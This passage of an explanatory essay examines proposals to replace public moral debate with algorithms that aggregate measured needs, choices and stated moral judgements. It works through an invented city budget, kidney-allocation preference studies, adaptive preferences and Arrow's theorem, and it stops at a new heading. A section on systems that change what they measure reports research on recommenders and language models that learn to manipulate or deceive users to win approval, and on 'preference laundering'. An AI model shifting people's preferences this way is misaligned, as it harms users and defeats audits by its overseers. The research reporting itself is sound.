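# Replacing Public Moral Debate with Algorithms That Aggregate Measured Preferences

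## What it means to replace public debate with measurement

In democracies, citizens, journalists and officials argue over what ought to be done, and then a vote settles the question. Some writers and engineers have proposed instead that a computer system measure what people want or need, combine the measurements and pick the option with the best score. In the strongest versions, the system decides moral questions as well as practical ones, without public debate beforehand.

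Suppose a city of 100,000 adults has $10 million left in its budget and two ways to spend it. One is a clinic on the east side, where 10,000 of those adults live and residents travel an hour to see a doctor. The other is a night bus service that would mostly help people in the rest of the city.

Suppose first that the city decides by argument and vote. At council hearings, a nurse describes patients who came to her too late. A cleaner from the west side explains that she walks home at three in the morning. Somebody points out that the city has already promised the east side a clinic twice, and that breaking the promise again would be unfair. An accountant finds that the bus plan leaves out the cost of drivers. A few west-siders who would gain from the buses decide to support the clinic instead, others don't, and the council votes.

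Now suppose the city leaves the decision to a system that adds up people's preferences. Every adult uses a phone app to score each use from 0 to 10 by how much they want it. The 10,000 east-siders give the clinic 9 and the buses 0, while the other 90,000 adults give the clinic 1 and the buses 3. The clinic gets 10,000 × 9 + 90,000 × 1 = 180,000 and the buses get 90,000 × 3 = 270,000, so the city buys buses. Nobody made a speech, but the app counted thousands of people who would never have gone to a hearing.

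### The terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason. One west-sider may rank the clinic first because her mother lives near the site, and another because he thinks the city owes it to the east side, but they have the same preference. A *moral judgement* is a person's claim that an option is right, wrong, fair or unfair, such as that breaking the promise again would be unfair. People can argue for or against a moral judgement, and it can be mistaken if moral claims can be true or false. The app records the second west-sider's ranking but not his judgement about what the city owes the east side.

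A *measured need* is a shortfall in something a person requires, such as calories or years of life. It is measured with an indicator, without asking what the person wants. If east-siders die six years younger than other residents, they have a measured need even if they would rather have buses. Planners can therefore allocate by need without consulting anyone's wishes.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgements into one collective ranking or choice. Adding up scores is one rule. Simple majority is another, and it also picks the buses here, by 90,000 to 10,000. A rule based only on the least satisfied resident picks the clinic, because the clinic's lowest score is 1 and the buses' lowest is 0.

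The *objective* is the quantity that the system maximizes or minimizes, in this case the total score. A *weight* sets how much one component of the objective counts relative to the others. So far every resident's score has had a weight of 1. If the city multiplies each east-side score by *w*, the clinic's total becomes 90,000*w* + 90,000, while the total for the buses stays at 270,000. The clinic has the higher total when *w* is greater than 2. A *constraint* is a condition that every permitted decision must meet, however well it scores on the objective. For example, a rule that no spending plan may leave any resident more than half an hour from a doctor would exclude the buses.

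*Legitimacy* is a decision-maker's standing to decide for others, as distinct from the quality of its decisions. An elected council generally has legitimacy even when it wastes $10 million, unlike a burglar who steals that sum from the treasury and spends it on exactly the right thing. *Public moral debate*, which political theorists also call deliberation, is the open exchange of reasons among citizens about what ought to be done, after which their views may change.

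### The four parts of a system

Every system of this kind has four parts. The first is measurement, which requires someone to decide whose wants or needs to record and how. An app for adult residents, for example, leaves out children and commuters from elsewhere. The second is aggregation, the rule that combines many people's records. The third is the objective, with its weights and constraints. It is chosen separately from the aggregation rule, so the city could keep adding but add up years of life gained instead of satisfaction. The fourth is revision, the authority of some person or body to change the objective, the weights, the constraints or the counted population, or to switch the system off. In the invented city, the result depends on whether *w* is 1 or 3, so whoever can edit that number has more influence than any resident with the app.

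The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly drew up a similar list in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), a chapter in a collection on government data. He argues that a well-regulated process needs a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is being achieved, algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive, and a periodic, deeper check on whether the algorithms are correct and perform as expected. His examples include control of a car's fuel mixture, spam filters, credit card fraud detection and a central bank's management of the money supply.

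This list does not include aggregation. O'Reilly can do without it because he starts from an outcome that everybody already understands and wants, which is a reasonable assumption for a spam filter. His periodic check covers only the algorithms. The goals are set in legislation, which he thinks should specify "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits" and leave the detail to rules that officials update as programmers update code. The legal scholar Karen Yeung also places the goal outside the system. Her definition of the field in *Algorithmic regulation* describes systems that continually collect data and refine their own operations, or prompt someone to refine them, "to attain a pre-specified goal".

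### Four degrees of delegation

How much of the debate disappears depends on how much a city, or a country, hands over. There are four degrees.

1. The system advises. It reports that the buses lead by 270,000 to 180,000, and the council argues and votes as before.
2. The system decides subject to veto. The money goes to the buses unless the council stops it within, say, thirty days.
3. The system decides alone, under an objective that people set. The council fixes the scoring, the weights and the constraints in advance, and the payment follows from the scores.
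4. The system also sets or updates the objective. It works out for itself how much an east-side score ought to count.

Actual proposals often slide from one degree to another. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, discusses the writer Jamie Susskind's idea of "data democracy", which would draw on travel patterns, purchases, searches, social media activity and even metabolic rates to build a continuous picture of what citizens want. Susskind imagines politicians consulting this picture when they make law, so the system only advises. But if processing preferences is all that politicians are for, Lechterman observes, a computer might do it more reliably, and it could implement policies as well as propose them. That is already a system deciding alone. The physicist César Hidalgo would give each citizen a personal bot to negotiate legislation with other people's bots. Lechterman's own thought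 experiment goes furthest. His "algocrat" would read everything that anyone has digitised, judge for itself which preferences deserve attention, and govern by its own view of justice. (The philosopher John Danaher uses *algocracy* more broadly, for public decision-making that algorithms structure in ways that limit human participation and understanding.)

A system replaces debate only if it decides alone, whether or not it also controls its own objective. If it only advises, it adds one more piece of evidence to the debate. If people can veto its decisions, they keep the final say, although a veto that a council never uses for ten years is almost the same as no veto. When the system decides alone under an objective that people set, citizens can still argue in advance about general questions, such as how much an east-side score should count, but they can't cite the nurse's patients to influence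 how this particular $10 million is spent. Central banks are a partial precedent, with people deciding instead of a machine. The law sets the bank's aims, and the bank then acts without a public vote on each decision. If the system also controls the objective, even the general argument has no effect on what happens.

Ordinary elections also aggregate preferences, since each ballot crudely measures one and majority rule combines them. Defenders of elections therefore can't object to aggregation itself, and the dispute is over what happens before and after the count. Proponents of what Lechterman calls aggregative democracy hold that political power is legitimate when decisions fairly satisfy the preferences of the people subject to them. On that view, a ballot is a way to measure preferences, and a better way should replace it. Many other democratic theorists think people form considered preferences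 only by exchanging reasons in public. They consider the hearing where some west-siders changed their minds part of the decision, along with the losing side's freedom to raise the matter again next year.

### A short history

The hope of replacing public debate with measurement is older than the computer. Engels, in *Socialism* (1880), credited the French reformer Henri de Saint-Simon with foreseeing that rule over men would turn into "an administration of things". Ben Kafka's history of the phrase, *The Administration of Things*, traces it instead to Saint-Simon's disciple Auguste Comte, who wanted scientific laws to replace arbitrary power. Engels, by contrast, meant that once social classes had gone, only production would need managing.

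From 1971 to 1973, Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile tried to build something like it, working with the British management theorist Stafford Beer on Project Cybersyn. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* recounts that telex machines were to carry production figures from nationalised factories to a single mainframe, where software looked for signs of trouble. Beer also planned meters of public satisfaction. P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk* reproduces a description by the critic Evgeny Morozov, in which citizens at home would move a pointer between extreme unhappiness and complete bliss, and a network would add up the readings for the whole country.

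Only a handful of prototype meters ever existed, according to Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2022). Shalizi compares Cybersyn itself to a modern dashboard. It raised alerts, usually too late, and managers had to find the remedies. The telex lines did help the government through a truck owners' strike in October 1972 by letting people send each other messages. A military coup ended the project in September 1973.

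O'Reilly's 2013 idea of "algorithmic regulation" kept the loop of measuring and adjusting but modeled it on business. He admired search engines, and taxi apps that use passenger ratings to drive out bad drivers.

### The case for measuring instead of arguing

Debate is slow. O'Reilly tells of an official in Honolulu who tried to change a practice and was told that the law forbade it. The law turned out to be a regulation, and the regulation a policy adopted twenty years earlier. People can also debate without knowing simple facts. O'Reilly found that a federal job-search site for veterans cost $5 million a year and had "a couple of hundred" users, or roughly $25,000 per user. The contract was up for renewal, and a senior official told him that routinely calculating the cost per user "would be a good idea".

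Debate is unequal as well. Lechterman notes that education, free time and an interest in politics help people take part. A cleaner who works nights may have none of these. Voting corrects only some of this inequality, because elections are rare, a ballot carries little information, some citizens face barriers to voting, and powerful groups influence which questions reach a vote. A system that measured everyone's preferences could include people who never take part in debate, and could do so every day.

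Another advantage of an algorithmic system is that its weights have to be written down somewhere. Any council that sees those scores and buys the buses has acted as if an east-side score should count no more than double, but it hasn't recorded that number. If the city publishes the system's number, residents can inspect it and complain about it, which is hard to do with the private reasoning of nine councillors.

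Many people seem open to the idea. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. The survey is five years old, though, and asked about replacing politicians, which people could support while still wanting public debate.

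Most of these complaints support better measurement, which a system that only advises would supply. Letting a system decide alone also requires assuming that people already agree on what they are trying to achieve, or that data can resolve their disagreements. In a 1958 lecture that Kafka quotes, Isaiah Berlin said that "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means", which experts or machines could settle. But Berlin thought that people do not agree on ends, and that political philosophy exists because they don't. One of O'Reilly's readers, McCormick, raised the same difficulty with him in 2014, asking how anyone could have a deep understanding of the desired outcome when the parties hold competing values. Morozov was harsher in a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*, calling the programme a utopia of "politics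 without politics" that treats conflict as something to clear up by collecting data. In his own chapter, O'Reilly partly concedes the point when he asks for "a strenuous discussion of the tradeoffs" over how much surveillance the benefits of measurement are worth.

The invented city has the same difficulty with *w*. Its residents may accept every score in the database and still disagree about whether two broken promises entitle the east side to a weight of 3. The city could poll them on the weight too, but it would then have to decide how to combine their answers and how much each person's answer should count. Counting everyone equally, the obvious choice, is also a moral judgement about fairness, and some east-siders would dispute it.

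## What is measured: needs, choices and moral judgements

The east side's shorter lives indicate needs, its residents' bus journeys show their choices, and their scores in the app record their moral judgements. A system could use any of these three kinds of data, but they can conflict. The same man may lack medical care, take the bus to a bar, and tell a pollster that public money should go to another neighbourhood.

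### Needs

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, ran a central planning office in revolutionary Bavaria for a few weeks in 1919. He had studied war economies, in which governments allocated coal, grain and labour directly, and he thought peacetime governments could do the same. His planners would work "in kind", without money as a unit of account. They would draw up several complete plans for the economy using statistics in tonnes of coal, calories, square metres of housing, hours of work and rates of illness. Each plan would come with a forecast of how people would live under it, and political representatives would pick one.

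Indicators like these have advantages over opinion because they cover infants and people too ill to answer a survey, and because nobody can raise life expectancy just by persuading residents to feel better. But physical quantities alone don't determine how to rank the plans.

Ludwig von Mises, an economist in Vienna, made this point in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Suppose a government is considering building a railway. The line would save labour and coal on transport but use up steel, machinery and other labour. With market prices, a planner can compare these gains and losses in money, because other firms bid for the same steel and their bids reflect what they could make with it. Without prices, the planner knows how many tonnes of steel the railway takes and how many hours of work it saves, but can't tell whether the work saved is worth the steel.

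Friedrich Hayek added, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), that no office could collect the relevant facts. They are scattered among millions of people, and many concern a particular time and place, such as which machine is standing idle this week. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. Sensors and cheap computers have weakened this argument but not refuted it. A city can now log every bus journey, but a cleaner who walks home at three in the morning may know that she would feel safe if the city repaired two street lamps, and never have had a reason to record that anywhere.

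Prices are also an incomplete measure of need, because they reflect what people will pay, and people with little money can't bid much for a doctor, however ill they are. Mises's argument is therefore much stronger for steel than for years of life. Neurath agreed that no common unit exists. In 1928 he gave the example of choosing between using up coal and using more human labour. The choice depends on how far one expects water and solar power to develop, and on how much risk one will accept that later generations freeze. He concluded that people have to choose between plans by political judgement.

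The invented city faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the clinic would add 300 years of life over a decade and the buses would prevent 40 assaults. The indicators provide both figures but no rate of exchange between them. A system that decides alone needs such a rate, so somebody has to provide it. Health economists use one in the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health. They get the fractions largely by asking people which trade-offs they would accept, so even a measure of needs can depend on stated preferences.

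### Choices

Many economists would rather watch what people do. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour only on observed purchases. If somebody buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Choices are harder to fake than opinions because choosing usually means giving something up. Shops and phones also record choices automatically.

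Records of people's choices don't include their reasons. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen imagines a dinner guest looking at a fruit basket. If one apple remains, she takes nothing, out of politeness. If two remain, she takes one. In the data, adding a second apple appears to reverse her ranking of "an apple" and "nothing". Anyone who knows the manners involved would see no inconsistency, but the data don't include them.

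A choice also depends on the options available. No buses run at three in the morning in the invented city, so a system that inferred demand from past journeys would find none at that hour, even if people wanted to travel then.

Software that infers preferences from clicks has to assume how preferences lead to clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a common model. A list of numbers *u* describes a user's tastes, and a list *x* describes an item. Among equally common items, the chance that the user picks *x* is proportional to e^(β *x*·*u*), where *x*·*u* measures how well the item matches her tastes and β sets how reliably she acts on them. Doubling β and halving *u* leaves every probability unchanged, so clicks alone can't distinguish an erratic person with strong tastes from a consistent person with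 weak ones. Somebody has to assume a value for β. The paper lists the need for such a model of user choice among the limitations of its method.

### Answers: consumers and citizens

The remaining option is to ask people. Economists often ask how much people would pay for something that has no market price, such as clean air or an undeveloped valley. The philosopher Mark Sagoff criticized the practice in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He had asked his students about Mineral King, a valley in California where Disney planned a ski resort. Few had been there or meant to go while it was wilderness, and many more would go if Disney built the resort. Yet almost all thought the government was wrong to allow it.

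Sagoff argues that the students answered as consumers when he asked where they would spend a weekend, and as citizens when he asked what the government should do. A citizen's answer is a claim about what is right for the community, and he thinks putting a price on it is a category mistake. A juror who believes the defendant is innocent would be baffled if the court asked how much she'd pay for an acquittal. Some people react similarly to willingness-to-pay surveys and refuse to name a figure. Analysts call these refusals protest answers and commonly drop them before averaging.

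Economists can reply that the students' verdict is just another preference, which a survey can measure by asking what people would pay to protect a valley they will never visit. The answers partly reflect how strongly people feel, but they give a rich objector more weight than a poor one with the same objection, and they don't show whether the objection is any good. A better reply is that the students gave up only an imaginary ski trip by objecting. This is a reason to distrust some answers people give as citizens, but it hardly shows that the same people's holiday plans are a better guide to public policy.

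The difference could change the result in the invented city. The app asked what residents wanted, and the buses won by 90,000 points. Suppose a differently worded question had led some west-siders to answer as citizens who think the city owes the east side a clinic. Without changing their minds, they might have scored the clinic 9 instead of 1 and the buses 1 instead of 3. Each of them would narrow the gap by 10 points, so just over 9,000 of them, or one west-sider in ten, would reverse the decision.

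### How steady the answers are

Researchers who want moral judgements usually avoid money and ask people to choose between two cases, as the Moral Machine website did with accidents involving self-driving cars. They then fit a model to the choices. In a kidney study, for instance, participants see two patients who need the same kidney and say which should get it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for such data, gives each feature of a patient a weight and assumes that

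log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁ × (difference in life gained) + β₂ × (difference in dependents) + …

where P(A) is the chance that the participant picks patient A. Say a participant's weights are 0.8 per decade of life gained and 0.5 per dependent. If A would gain one decade more than B but has one dependent fewer, the sum is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the model predicts that the participant picks A about 57% of the time.

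Most such surveys ask each person each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put the same questions to the same people repeatedly over two weeks. They recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and asked each person to judge 60 pairs of fictional patients per session, for up to ten sessions. The smaller study described patients by decades of life gained from a transplant, child dependents, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis and past serious crimes. The larger one used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

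Participants saw the same six pairs of patients in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a pair. They intended three of the pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. Many participants dropped out, and the results are based on the 19 people in one study and 52 in the other who answered at least half of the 600 questions.

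A participant's stability on a repeated pair is the share of occasions on which she picked her more frequent choice, so somebody who picks A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. On the easy pairs, more than 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and stability was also about 99%. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, stability fell to between 85.8% and 87.9%. Only one pair in the smaller study was controversial, with stability of 89.7%. The paper's detailed results therefore imply that answers to controversial pairs changed about 10 to 14% of the time, although its abstract gives 10 to 18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

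These figures make people look more consistent than they are, because the lowest possible score is 50%. A participant who answered by coin toss all twenty times would score about 59% on average.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On all three controversial pairs in the larger study, participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. They could also take back each choice before confirming it, but did so less than 2% of the time. The difficulty of the choice explains more. When Boerstler and colleagues used each person's fitted weights to score the two patients, closer scores went with less stable answers (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs). The researchers don't claim to have shown that difficulty caused the changes. Some participants may have been indifferent and picked either patient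 without changing their minds, although the researchers point out that the patients would not be indifferent.

The researchers also trained a separate prediction model on each session and compared the models' choices across all pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, only about six percentage points more than models of two different people (73.4%). Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only sixty answers, since models of an artificial participant who followed fixed rules agreed only 88.6% of the time.

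The samples were small and mostly American, participants had nothing at stake, and the questions covered only kidney allocation. In a large population, random changes of mind would also largely cancel out, unless something like a news story moved everyone in the same direction. But instability is still a problem for anyone fitting weights to one person's answers. Almost any weights give the same result for an easy pair, so estimating how many dependents are worth a decade of life depends mostly on close pairs, where answers are least stable.

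### What the fitted model leaves out

Even if people's answers were stable, a model could predict their choices while misrepresenting their reasoning. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and why. Ten used thresholds or other nonlinear scales. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. A model that gives every dependent the same weight, fitted to this participant's answers, will tend to undervalue the first child and overvalue the second.

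Other participants let one feature change the weight of another. Some counted children only if they were young, and one gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Many people also ruled out some features as unfair, or would use them only to break ties. These rules act as constraints, which a weighted sum can't fully reproduce. Many participants said that weighing and adding up features best described their own method, but none of those who discussed their weights could give precise ones.

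Participants also supported the same feature for different reasons. Some wanted to favour patients who had waited longest because their need was more urgent, others because they had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because it was their turn. All three groups could give identical answers to every question in a survey. If better dialysis made waiting safe and painless, only the third reason would still apply, but a model fitted to the old answers could not be used to identify who held it. Participants' reasons for considering a patient's drinking also differed. Some were making a prediction, that a heavy drinker might damage the new kidney, while others blamed the patient for past drinking.

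Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their view of it. Keswani and colleagues interpret this as people working out their preferences as they talked. On that reading, some of the instability in the earlier study may have come from people thinking the question through, and a designer who averages their answers loses the more considered ones along with the whims. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these patterns are, but they do show that the patterns exist, and each one violates an assumption of the simple linear model.

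Language models can imitate moral judgement more flexibly because they can take in a patient's description in ordinary words. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, released in 2024 and 2025, with data from earlier studies of people. On 14 pairs of patients, people chose against the majority 17.31% of the time, while the models chose against their own usual answers between 0.24% and 6.19% of the time. The models mostly agreed with people on easy cases but differed on controversial ones. For example, people generally gave more weight to a patient's age than to drinking, and many of the models did the reverse.

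The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, while the models hardly ever did, even when the researchers reworded it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The researchers also trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The best of them went from predicting 58% of people's choices to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. These models also began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

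Sixty runs of a single model can be expected to vary less than the answers of 60 people, which limits what the results show about any one person. Dickerson and colleagues respond that a hospital would query a single system repeatedly, and its patients would live with that system's spread of answers. Newer models may also do better. But a resident's inability to decide between two patients is itself information, and a system that always picks one discards it.

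### Wants that shrink to fit

The measurements discussed so far were incomplete or noisy, but the preferences existed independently of the result. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher, questioned that independence in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and so no longer has an unmet wish. Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be a test of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. He called such wants *adaptive preferences* and distinguished them from the result of deliberate self-discipline, such as a monk training himself to want less, because the fox's taste changed without his noticing.

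Sen gave statistical evidence of the problem in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). A survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, asked people about their own health. Nearly half of the widowers said it was poor or indifferent, compared with about one widow in forty, although widows were badly deprived. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, and who apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see their condition as bad. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that governments should look at what people are actually able to do and be. In such cases, measuring needs has a clear advantage over asking people about them, since counting calories would have revealed the malnutrition whatever the women said.

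People's scores can depend on what they have adapted to. Suppose east-siders rate their access to a doctor out of 10, taking off one point for every ten minutes the trip takes beyond what they consider normal. The trip takes 60 minutes. A resident who considers 20 minutes normal gives a 6. Her neighbour, who stopped expecting anything better years ago and considers 55 minutes normal, gives a 9.5. If a new clinic cuts the trip to 30 minutes, both save half an hour, but her score rises by 3 points to 9, while her neighbour's rises by half a point to 10. A system that spends money where scores will rise most would therefore spend less on a district the further its residents had lowered their expectations.

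### Systems that change what they measure

Nobody in Elster's fable benefits from the fox's change of taste, but a system scored on people's reactions gets a higher score when their tastes change in this way. Suppose all the east-siders at first regard a 20-minute journey as normal. The system can either build the clinic or send residents weekly messages about districts where people travel for 90 minutes, until they regard 55 minutes as normal.

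| | Trip to a doctor | Score residents give afterwards | Score if 20 minutes is normal | Score if 55 minutes is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the clinic | 30 minutes | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Send the messages | 60 minutes | 9.5 | 6 | 9.5 |

A system that maximizes the score residents give afterwards chooses the messages over the clinic, 9.5 to 9, but only because the messages lower the residents' standard between the decision and the score. The clinic scores higher when both options are judged by the same standard, whether that is the original one (9 to 6) or the lowered one (10 to 9.5).

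Carroll, Foote and colleagues set out the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The usual model of a system that acts step by step has states, actions and a fixed reward function that scores each step. In their version, the reward function R_θ depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, and the system's actions can change θ. A system that scores each step with the reward function the person has at that step maximizes the sum of R_θₜ over all steps *t*. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement do roughly this.

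In the paper's example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it changes him, and he scores each later exposure +100. The system's total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 after three steps and 800 after ten. Leaving him alone would earn it zero. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which the person has two possible reward functions and the change is permanent. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best one without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

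Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead won't change Bob for the sake of later gains, but it may serve clickbait because it ignores the user's later loss of trust.

The 2022 recommender paper had already measured the effect with simulated users. Judged by the preferences users ended up with, a system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 and a short-sighted system scored 5.71. Judged by the preferences users started with, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Carroll and colleagues then trained a system with extra credit for serving users' initial preferences and the ones they would have developed while browsing random items. It scored 5.28 by users' current preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones. They designed the simulation so that the incentive would appear, and they say real settings may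 lack it, so these results show that the effect can happen, but not how often it does.

Later work found the same tendency in chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to get approval through manipulation, even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives become the user's preferences after long interaction. An auditor who then compared the system's decisions with the user's preferences would find that they matched.

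An obvious fix is to score everything by the preferences people had at the start. In the table this picks the clinic, but it also ties people to opinions they might have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when the designers measured his preferences. The fix also doesn't help the neighbour who had already settled for 55 minutes before anyone measured preferences.

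The paper compares eight objectives, and each fails in some cases. One of the more careful ones permits only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every version of the person, and then ranks those policies to find the best. It would favour building the clinic, which improves on the present by both standards in the table. In Bob's case it would favour doing nothing, because his two selves disagree about everything. Such a rule would also exclude many schools and therapists, because some earlier version of the student or patient would have resented their work.

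### Is it paternalistic to filter preferences?

In these cases, a designer is tempted to correct the data by discounting preferences that look adaptive or replacing them with what people would want in better circumstances. Critics call this paternalism. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan discusses women in a community in Old Delhi who veil. Many of them dislike parts of the practice, value other parts, and keep to it after considering both. An outsider who dismisses their preference as a symptom of oppression discards the judgement of the people who know the situation best.

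The objection is convincing when the filter overrides someone's view of how to live, but much weaker in the cases that worried Sen. A doctor can examine the widows near Calcutta, find that they are ill and tell them so, without deciding anything about how they should live. The objection is also weak in the case of the city's messages. The residents who gave 9.5 meant it, and a city that accepts their score out of respect for their preferences will keep paying for messages.

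But correcting the data requires somebody to choose the correct version. Carroll and colleagues call this "privileged reward". They see nothing wrong with it if the designer chooses well, but they think that is difficult in complex settings. If the designer works for the city, officials can discount any preference they find inconvenient by classifying it as adaptive. If an east-sider opposes the clinic because she distrusts the hospital that would run it, they might give her opposition half weight.

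Restricting the system is less intrusive than correcting the people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and over a given period. Residents could still change their minds for their own reasons, and nobody would edit their answers. The messages would violate a tight enough limit, but too tight a limit has drawbacks. In the simulations of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the more strongly a system stuck to people's past preferences, the worse off the population was, although the paper suggests that a system that updates quickly may avoid some of the damage.

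Elster proposed a test that does not require an expert to judge what people want. He argued that if a person is free both to do something and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her wish to do it. The city could apply this test by opening a clinic on the east side for a year and then asking residents again how long a normal trip to the doctor is. Those who still say 55 minutes would at least be saying so with a nearer doctor available. The trial would cost a year's rent and salaries, and the city would still have to decide whose answers to use if residents who had tried the clinic disagreed with those who had never gone.

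## Turning many preferences into one decision

Even if the city knew each resident's preferences exactly, and those preferences never changed, it would still have to choose an aggregation rule.

### Majorities that go in circles

With only two options, simple majority is hard to fault. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that copes with any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when votes change. The trouble starts with a third option. Suppose somebody proposes spending the $10 million on a tax rebate, and three residents rank the options like this:

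| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | buses | rebate |
| Ben | buses | rebate | clinic |
| Chloe | rebate | clinic | buses |

Ana and Chloe prefer the clinic to the buses, Ana and Ben prefer the buses to the rebate, and Ben and Chloe prefer the rebate to the clinic. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern that the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the city compares two options at a time and drops the loser, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the winner.

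Such cycles seem to be rare in practice. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, explains that they are likely only when people are spread almost evenly across all possible rankings. In a large electorate, even a slight lean towards some rankings usually makes a cycle very unlikely. The city may never encounter a cycle, but its system still needs a rule for handling one.

### Arrow's theorem

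In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. He proved that with more than two options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet five modest conditions at once.

| Condition | What it requires | The cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | It breaks down when people disagree in a way it doesn't allow for |
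| Collective rationality | The collective ranking covers every option and has no cycles | Some options have no place in the ranking, or the group goes in circles |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too | The system sometimes overrules a unanimous public |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | A change of mind about a third option can reverse the result |
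| Non-dictatorship | No single person's ranking always prevails | One person decides everything |

Many practical rules violate independence. One is the Borda count, which with three options gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. In a committee of five, suppose three members rank the clinic first, the buses second and the rebate third, and the other two rank the buses first, the clinic second and the rebate third. The clinic gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and the buses get 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the clinic wins. Then the two bus supporters decide they prefer the rebate to the clinic and move it up to second place. The clinic drops to 6 points and the buses stay at 7, so the buses win even though nobody has changed their mind about whether the clinic is better than the buses.

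A defender of the Borda count might reply that somebody who ranks the rebate between the buses and the clinic probably sees a wide gap between those two, and that the result should reflect it. But if strength of feeling matters, a designer can ask about it directly, as the city's app does. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that work from rankings, so it doesn't apply to a system that adds up scores, but such a system has to assume that one person's score can be compared with another's.

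### Adding up scores

Suppose three people are choosing between two options. Dana values option A at 10 and option B at 0. The other two each value A at 0 and B at 4. A wins on the raw totals, 10 to 8. But suppose a designer suspects that Dana uses bigger numbers than other people, and rescales everyone's scores so that each person's favourite counts as 1 and their least favourite as 0. A's total is then 1 and B's is 2, so B wins.

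Both methods are arithmetically correct. The raw sum assumes that a point means the same for everyone, so Dana would gain two and a half times as much from A as either of the others would from B. Rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Economists call such an assumption an *interpersonal comparison of utility*, where utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Observing Dana's choices can't settle which assumption is right, because she would make the same choices if her numbers were 100 and 0.

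In the city, an east-sider's two scores are 9 points apart and a west-sider's are 2 points apart. The clinic gets 40% of all the points when the city adds up raw scores, but only 10% after rescaling, because rescaling gives a resident who travels an hour to a doctor no more influence than one who mildly prefers buses. Some people would call that a fair application of one person, one vote, while others would object that it discards the most important fact about the east side, which is how strongly its residents prefer the clinic.

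Rescaling also brings back the problem of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose there is also an option C, which Dana values at 0 and the other two value at −36. The other two's scales now run from −36 to 4, so A is worth 0.9 to each of them and B is worth 1. Adding C makes A win by 2.8 to 2, even though C is nobody's favourite and two of the three people detest it.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Sen's objection

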